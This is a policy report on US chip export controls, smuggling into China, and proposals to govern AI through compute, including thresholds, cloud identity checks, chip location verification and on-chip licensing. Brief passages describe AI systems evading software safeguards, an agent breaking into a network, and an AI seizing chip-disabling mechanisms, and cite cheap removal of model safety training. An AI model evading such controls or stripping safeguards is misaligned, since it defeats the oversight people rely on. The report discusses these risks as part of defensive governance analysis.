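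Data centres that already rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Companies reacted before the deadline. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

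### How many chips reached China anyway

Estimates of AI chip smuggling into China vary widely because the sales are secret. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The highest recent estimate, from Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, is a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million H100s, or about 750,000 of the newer Blackwell chips, which use more power.

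Part of the evidence that advanced GPUs reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia comes from public trade records. China records imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan records sending there. Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts only toward China's total. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for an ordinary server and about right for one with eight advanced GPUs.

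The trade figures account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 GPUs, which would use 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, from re-exports through the United States, which they believe are the largest source, and from data they sell to subscribers. A high average price also doesn't show whether a particular server had a licence. The trade figures make large-scale smuggling very likely, but the 1.5-gigawatt total is much less certain.

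Prosecutors have proved or alleged much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025 (cited in Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of the think tank's middle estimate for a single year. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips.

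A larger investigation became public in December 2026. The Justice Department had recently sent Nvidia subpoenas, treating it as a witness and not a suspect, according to ABC News's *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). Prosecutors were asking about the alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro and about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Super Micro said Megaspeed had never been its customer.

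Until November 2026 a company in Singapore could buy the chips and legally rent them to Chinese customers, so the $13.3 billion is not an estimate of smuggling. The size of the contracts suggests that legal rental may have mattered at least as much as smuggling. Renting was also much less risky for a Chinese developer with a good connection.

### China's own chips, and what its developers say

The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The best Ascend chip, the 910C, has a TPP of about 12,800, four-fifths that of an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal 160,000 H100s on paper, about as many as Microsoft bought in 2023. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Both figures may be skewed, because Kessler was defending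 his own policy and Huawei had good reason to sound ambitious.

Huawei's earlier output depended partly on another leak in the export controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a foundry to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry can rely on an approved designer or another accepted form of proof. The November 2026 rule narrowed those options. Huawei has difficulty obtaining both processors and memory, because its Chinese manufacturer cannot buy the best lithography machines and China's memory makers are still learning to produce high-bandwidth memory.

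Chinese developers have said fairly consistently that they need more computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Developers who are behind have a motive to blame the hardware, but these companies also spent heavily on renting chips abroad, which they probably would not have done if they had enough at home.

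### Whether the controls bought time

Supporters of the controls can point to Epoch AI figures, cited by Gomes, showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known GPU clusters in 2025 and China about 15%. If compute determines how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve, a gap of five to one should slow Chinese developers even when their ideas are as good. On this view, smuggling is a sign that the controls work, because buyers would not smuggle chips they could order normally. Smuggled chips also cost more, arrive in small batches and come without the maker's support.

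Opponents reply that American companies such as Microsoft would have built more than Chinese ones such as Alibaba anyway, because they have richer customers and easier access to investment. They add that Epoch AI's figures would miss secret clusters. Both points are fair and make it hard to say how much of the gap is due to the controls. But Chinese companies were trying to buy more chips than they could get, so the controls must account for some of it.

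The resulting delay is harder to estimate. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released strong models despite the restrictions, which Gomes takes as evidence that controls alone cannot prevent such models from appearing. That is true, but a policy that fails to prevent a model could still delay it by some months or limit how many people can use it. DeepSeek's early models are also a poor test of the controls, because the company trained them on H800s that it could buy legally under the first rule.

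### Whether they leaked and helped Chinese chip makers

Each rule left a legal way around it, sometimes for years, which is the best evidence of leakage. Nvidia sold the A800 for about a year and then the H20 for more than a year, and renting chips remained legal for four years. If SemiAnalysis is right, smugglers also brought in several times as many chips as Kessler estimates Huawei could make in 2025. Gomes adds that people denied access tend to move to channels that are harder to watch. A regulator can inspect a well-known cloud company's records but may not know that a warehouse of smuggled servers exists.

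Supporters of the controls answer that these were faults of design and enforcement, and that BIS has now corrected several of them. This is partly convincing, since BIS fixed the connection test after about a year. But it acknowledged the rental problem in 2023 and did not fix it until late 2026, and in the meantime Chinese companies trained models on rented chips.

In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule would lead buyers to replace American chips with foreign products, including Chinese ones. Another commenter predicted that manufacturers would remove American parts from their designs. Nvidia has since made the same argument about Chinese substitutes. Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from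 Nvidia, and their money and experience help it improve its chips and the software that runs on them.

China had been trying to replace foreign chips since well before 2022, and its government discouraged purchases of the H20 just after Washington agreed to allow them, so selling more American chips would not necessarily have stopped the effort. The controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory make Chinese substitutes harder to produce. The chip controls probably increased demand for Huawei's products, while the equipment controls limited its supply. If Chinese factories overcome those limits, the United States will have lost both the sales and most of its influence over who gets the chips.

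## Proposals to regulate AI through computing power

Export controls restrict chip sales mainly by country and do little to govern how permitted buyers use the chips. Many researchers think governments could use their control over the chip supply more precisely, to find out who is training very large models, impose safety requirements on those models, and cut off developers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues made the most detailed case for this in 2024. They argue that compute suits regulation because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few firms make the chips.

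### Testing the four properties

Compute is detectable because large training runs need large buildings. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A data centre that size needs permits and a big power connection, and satellites can photograph it. But finding the building doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

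Smaller training runs are much harder to detect. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether that method can keep up with the largest models.

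Excludability, the ability to stop others from using a chip, is strongest in the cloud, where the provider keeps the chip and can cut off a customer's access. A company that sells a chip loses that ability on delivery, as the smuggling of chips into China shows.

Regulators can count chips and operations far more easily than they can measure talent or ideas, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for a general model like GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Developers report the compute totals, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

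The supply chain's concentration is the best supported of the four properties today, but it may not last if Chinese factories catch up.

The case for regulating compute is therefore strong for the largest training runs in big data centres and much weaker for small specialised models.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is safe, and the Commission can designate a model below it as risky. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,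 whichever is higher. Gomes notes that the Commission's guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, a category with lighter duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to get permission before training a model.

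Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The 70-billion-parameter example used earlier, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both. At the speed Meta achieved and a rental price of $2 per H100-hour, reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million and reaching 10^26 about $140 million. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million, but the speed and price in their footnote give about $520 million. Their $100 million figure matches a run the size of GPT-4's, which used about a fifth as much compute. Any of these costs would exclude university groups and nearly all small start-ups.

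In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a small one might help someone design a pathogen. The order also covered any data centre with fast links and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s and enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

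Developers can stay under a threshold in several ways. They can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold. They can also use more compute on each answer instead of on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. California's threshold includes compute used for later fine-tuning, but neither it nor the EU's includes inference.

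Better training methods also steadily lower the compute needed for a given ability. Thresholds still have one practical advantage over tests of what a model can do, because the developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. Most of the researchers Ansari surveys would therefore keep thresholds as a first screen and add tests of the finished model.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

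Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies could check customers much as banks do. Under a "know your customer" rule, a provider would verify who is renting a large amount of compute, who ultimately owns the company, and what it plans to do. Biden's order called for such checks on foreign customers. The export rule of November 2026 creates a similar need, because a data centre operator can't tell how much it rents to Chinese companies without knowing who owns its tenants.

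Providers already record how many chips each customer uses, of what kind, for how long and how the chips are linked, because they need this for billing, so they would not have to read anyone's code. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the Sastry paper, under which providers would keep a running total for each customer and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At Meta's speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, so a warning set at a tenth of that threshold would come after about 7 million, which hardly any customer would reach by accident.

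A customer could try to stay below the warning level by splitting a job among several providers. BLOOM's training could in theory be divided into 58 parts of 10^22 FLOP each, according to a study by the research organisation RAND that Ansari cites. But the parts of a training run depend on one another, so the customer would have to keep passing results between clouds, which slows the work. Providers could catch more of this splitting by pooling their usage totals, but that would mean sharing commercial secrets. Google and Meta train on their own chips and have no outside provider to check them, so a rule for cloud providers would also need a reporting requirement for developers.

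Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also enforce safety rules, for example by asking for audit results before a very large deployment and cutting off customers who break the terms. They would leave the decision to a regulator, because a cloud company earns more by approving deployments. Several of the biggest cloud companies also compete with their customers in AI, which seems an equally good reason to use a regulator.

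Checking the owners of a company that rents 10,000 chips has little effect on individual privacy, but monitoring the enormous number of small inference requests that providers handle would expose what ordinary people ask. Sastry and colleagues hope that new techniques will let a provider prove that a job complied with the rules without revealing anything else, though nobody has shown this working for a large training run.

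### Registering and locating chips

Regulators would need to know who has the chips held outside the big cloud companies. A registry would give each accelerator a unique number and record every change of owner from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Border guards can detect uranium by its radiation but can't detect a GPU that way, so a registry needs some other check that the chips are where their owners report them to be.

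One such check works remotely. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can't make a distant chip seem close unless someone extracts its key. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could sign the replies.

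A disconnected chip won't reply, so a missing reply is only a reason to investigate. The check also shows a chip's location but not its user, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China.

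Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of a location check on every chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, adds that inspections should be random or at short notice, since a buyer who knows the date can hide the evidence. An earlier draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had specifically required location verification. A Senate version would have required it within 180 days and ordered a study of stronger measures against tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

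The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Still, it is plausible because the timing method would use hardware already in the H100.

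The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would allow more exports, because without them officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous licensing, which makes smuggling easier. It also says the checks protect privacy. A position accurate to a few hundred kilometres reveals little, but foreign buyers may still dislike having their chips report to an American system.

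On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills meant to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December both chambers still had to vote on the text. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so some version of the Act will probably become law. In May the Senate had passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner.

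### Licences and limits inside the chip

The most ambitious proposals would build the controls into the chip. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari describes, each chip has an allowance that runs down as it works. An authority regularly sends a signed digital licence to renew the allowance, and the chip stops working if no licence arrives. Another proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. Parts of the idea are familiar, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

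Petrie would spread the check over thousands of small blocks, so that disabling one would achieve little. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have enough room for good protection against attack.

An alternative called FlexHEG would seal the AI chip in a case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The second processor could confirm to an inspector that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

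Regulators could also limit the speed of links between chips. Chips in an approved group would communicate at full speed, but their links to chips outside the group would run below 1 gigabyte a second, a fiftieth of the speed in Meta's Llama 3 cluster. Small users would hardly notice. Some scientific computing would suffer, however, and training methods that need less communication are making it easier to train models under such a limit.

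Ansari's review, published in April 2026, sorts 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's reading of other people's work. Ansari did not build any of the mechanisms or formally survey experts. The table gives some of the ratings and the main problem with each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off cloud customers | Deployable now | Doesn't reach developers that own their chips |
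| Inspecting data centres | Deployable now | Takes many inspectors and can't be continuous |
| Identity checks by clouds | Near-term | Customers can split work among providers |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Secure identification needs more research |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Nobody knows how well they resist large-scale spoofing |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
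| Hardware off-switch | Needs research | Nobody has made one and tested it against physical attack |
| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative | No agreed speed that stops large training runs but allows other work |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype and no agreed way to choose the parties |

The mechanisms near the top could be enough for a government regulating its own companies, but rival countries would need several of those near the bottom to verify a treaty.

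Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in 2026, the controls would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also guesses that chipmaking will remain concentrated enough for such designs to be imposed until some time between 2032 and 2036. Both ranges are rough, but they leave little time for delay.

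### Slowing AI down in hardware

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose hardware that can reduce an AI system's performance by degrees rather than shut it off, because it may be unclear how serious a threat is. They are mainly worried about a system that misbehaves while its rightful owner is running it. Such a system might get around software safeguards, so they want the limit in the hardware, where software can't reach it.

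Much of an AI chip's work is moving data, and Ma and Forzani restrict that movement in four ways. One limit shrinks the chip's shared cache, a store of fast memory, and another delays the cache's responses. A third reduces how often the cache can respond, and the fourth reduces how many parts of its own memory each core can use at once. Ma and Forzani tested the limits by running calculations typical of language models on a detailed software model of Nvidia's A100. The table gives the loss of speed at the strongest setting, separately for reading a prompt and for writing an answer, and the number of flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each, that the design adds to the chip.

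| Limit | Speed lost reading | Speed lost writing | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Slower shared cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer cache replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to each core's memory | 63% | 17% | 0 |

No single limit slows both kinds of work severely, so a regulator would probably want at least two. All four limits together would add about 26,000 flip-flops, which is well under a million transistors on a chip with 54 billion. For prompt reading, performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper gives the longest time as about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at the A100's clock speed take about 57 microseconds.

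Ma and Forzani also tested six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific computing. Most slowed much less than the language models did, although one physics simulation slowed noticeably when they restricted each core's memory. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly all of them.

This is the most concrete evidence so far that a chip could throttle AI with little added circuitry, but all the slowdowns come from simulation, and nobody has made such a chip. The flip-flop count leaves out other circuitry and the secure system that would turn the limits on. Ma and Forzani deliberately leave open how anyone would detect misbehaviour and who would give the order. The limits also can't distinguish a dangerous language model from a harmless one.

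Slowing an AI agent to a fifth of its speed would give people more time to stop it while it was breaking into a network. The slowdown would do little to stop a user who wants one dangerous answer and can wait a few more seconds for it. A company with spare chips could also make up for the lost speed by using five times as many, unless the regulator throttled those too.

### Tampering and chips already sold

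An on-chip control has to keep working even if the chip's owner tries to remove it. Ansari considers three kinds of opponent: companies avoiding fees or reports, well-funded groups with specialist equipment, and governments with their own semiconductor laboratories. Existing protections could in principle stop most companies, but they could not reliably stop the other two.

Ansari replies that a control doesn't have to be unbreakable. Physically altering thousands of chips one at a time would be extremely expensive, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors look for violations. This argument is reasonable for a treaty between countries that admit inspectors, but it helps less with smuggled chips, which no inspector will see. A design flaw could also affect every chip of that type at once.

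Controls built into new chips would leave older ones unrestricted, as Nvidia's mining limiter did. A software update could add location checks to existing H100s, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

### Who controls the switch, and whether the rules survive

A government that can disable chips abroad could use that power in a trade dispute as easily as against a dangerous AI system. Hackers or an AI system might also take control of the mechanism that disables the chips. Sastry and colleagues raise these dangers, call hardware enforcement "highly speculative" and think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

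One safeguard would be to require several governments or independent bodies to approve an order, as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. But if every signatory had to agree, any one of them could block legitimate work. A majority rule would reduce that problem, but a country outside the majority would still depend on others to keep its data centres running. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't turn off a country's reactors remotely, and countries that import chips will probably resist giving anyone that power over their computers. Some may buy from Huawei instead.

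Courts and newly elected governments can also overturn rules on compute. Biden's order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, and critics argued that this stretched the law too far. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on this. In December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which put laws like California's at risk. An act of Congress is harder to undo than an executive order. Governments also have long experience of controlling exports of physical goods, whereas the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

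### Why most proposals leave out gaming cards

Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware from nearly all of these controls. A single gaming card is useless for training a very large model, and monitoring millions of home computers would be expensive and intrusive. There are far fewer data-centre AI chips to monitor. They made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The export controls on the RTX 4090, a gaming card, are an exception.

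The exemption depends on gaming cards remaining a poor substitute for accelerators. Sastry and colleagues accept that a determined group might one day train a large model on many linked cards, and that governments would then have to rely more on other rules.

Gaming cards can already run and modify smaller open-weight models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Under the European guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on new duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes argues that a change this small would not qualify. A person who did this at home would not cross a compute threshold, rent cloud computing or need a registered chip, so only laws on how people use a model would apply.

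## How much hardware a given level of AI needs, and how fast that falls

The case for exempting gaming cards weakens as AI needs less hardware to run. Whether controlling chips amounts to controlling AI depends on what people want to do with AI. A chip shortage is a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to build a more capable model than any before it, or to run a model for millions of users. It is a much weaker obstacle to people who are content to match the leaders a few months or a year later.

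### The falling price of a given score

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

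The cost of reaching a given score fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. It falls fastest when the score has just been reached, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium. If so, some of the early fall comes from lower profits rather than savings in hardware.

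Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in the price of a given level of AI. Roodman and Bye estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, this price falls six times as fast as the price of compute, which means compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. The remaining factor of 8 or 9 must come from models that need less arithmetic for the same answer, software that uses the chips better, and lower profit margins.

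Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by only 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, whereas Zhu's index covers a broad range of models on sale, which probably explains much of the difference. The faster figure seems more relevant here, because someone who only wants a given capability can use the cheapest model that has it. But Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks suspected of leaking into training data changed the result by 0.49 log points a year. A change of that size could turn a 2-fold fall into a 1.3-fold or a 3.4-fold one, so all of these rates are rough.

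### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Legal thresholds are based on training compute, and the price of running a model is an imperfect guide to how much compute its training took. Developers increasingly train small models on enormous amounts of text, which lowers the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year in open-weight models since 2022. The training compute needed for a given ability therefore probably falls more slowly than 13-fold a year.

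Whatever the rate is, the time a fixed threshold keeps covering an ability is

years covered = log(compute needed at first ÷ threshold) ÷ log(factor by which the need falls each year).

Suppose training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP when the ability first appears, and the law covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the threshold covers new models with that ability for about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). The table gives other cases.

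| Compute needed falls each year by | Ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP | Ability that first takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 4 months |

A legislature could lower the threshold as AI needs less compute, but the law would soon cover developers with much smaller budgets. If the compute needed for a given level of AI falls 3-fold a year, the threshold would have to drop from 10^25 to about 10^23 FLOP within four years. At the rental price and speed used earlier, the cost of a training run at the threshold would fall from about $14 million to about $170,000, which a university group might be able to afford.

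Recent models suggest that coverage can end even sooner. Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
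| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Grok 4 within seven months with about 86 times less compute. All three Chinese models in the table fall below the European threshold, while GPT-4, which they easily outperform, is above it.

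These pairs make progress look faster than it generally is. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and Grok 4's training run seems to have been unusually inefficient, since GPT-5 scored higher with an eighth as much compute. A model that learned from a stronger model's answers also benefited from compute that isn't counted in its own total. The reason for the drop hardly matters to a regulator, though, because a model with the same ability still appeared below the compute threshold within months.

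### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people took it as proof that a developer no longer needed many chips. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil described R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Much of the excitement was about the training cost of roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek had published a month earlier for V3, the base model for R1.

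The $5.6 million figure is the rental value of the chips for one training run. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 2.788 million hours on H800s, the slower-linked version of the H100, and assumes a price of $2 an hour. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also omits salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. A newcomer with $5.6 million and no hardware would have needed someone willing to rent out the cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each.

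V3 still saved compute. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model of the same size that used every parameter for each token would have taken about 18 times as much.

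Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a fair comparison for DeepSeek V3 because both developers published the details of their training. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models on an average of four benchmarks, with the best result of the period set to 100. The Llama model, from July 2024, scored 86. DeepSeek V3 came out five months later and scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5, after using less than a tenth of Meta's compute. Because of its methods, DeepSeek didn't need a cluster of 16,000 chips, but it still needed about 2,000 linked accelerators and used them for many more hours than the widely quoted figure includes.

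### What fits on a gaming card

Someone who downloads a finished model avoids the cost of training it. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far models that fit on a single top gaming card trailed the best models of any kind. The average lag ranged from 6.3 months on a combined index of benchmarks to 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

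The longer lag on LM Arena may be closer to what users would notice, because developers can tune a small model for well-known tests more easily than for strangers' questions. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer for this reason. But the small models' LM Arena ratings were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best models, so the gap was narrowing.

Epoch AI calculated that at about 4 bits per parameter, with 8,000 tokens of conversation, a 24 GB RTX 4090 can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters and a 32 GB RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, need more memory for the conversation. Epoch AI notes that some already averaged 20,000 tokens an answer, which would take 15 GiB instead of 6.6. With the other assumptions unchanged, that lowers the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion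 parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports that severe software bottlenecks hold such models back even where the card has enough memory.

The delay for home users still seemed to be about a year in February 2026. Gomes notes that Alibaba released its Qwen 3.5 family that month, with compressed versions for people to run locally. The hosted version of the 35-billion-parameter model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, and o3, released ten months earlier. A 4-bit copy on an RTX 5090 would probably score slightly less.

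Larger open-weight models are much closer to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days after closed models open-weight models reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. These comparisons cover only released models, so open-weight models are presumably further behind what the leading companies have internally.

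Open-weight models have lagged somewhat further behind in hacking, one of the abilities that worry governments most. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

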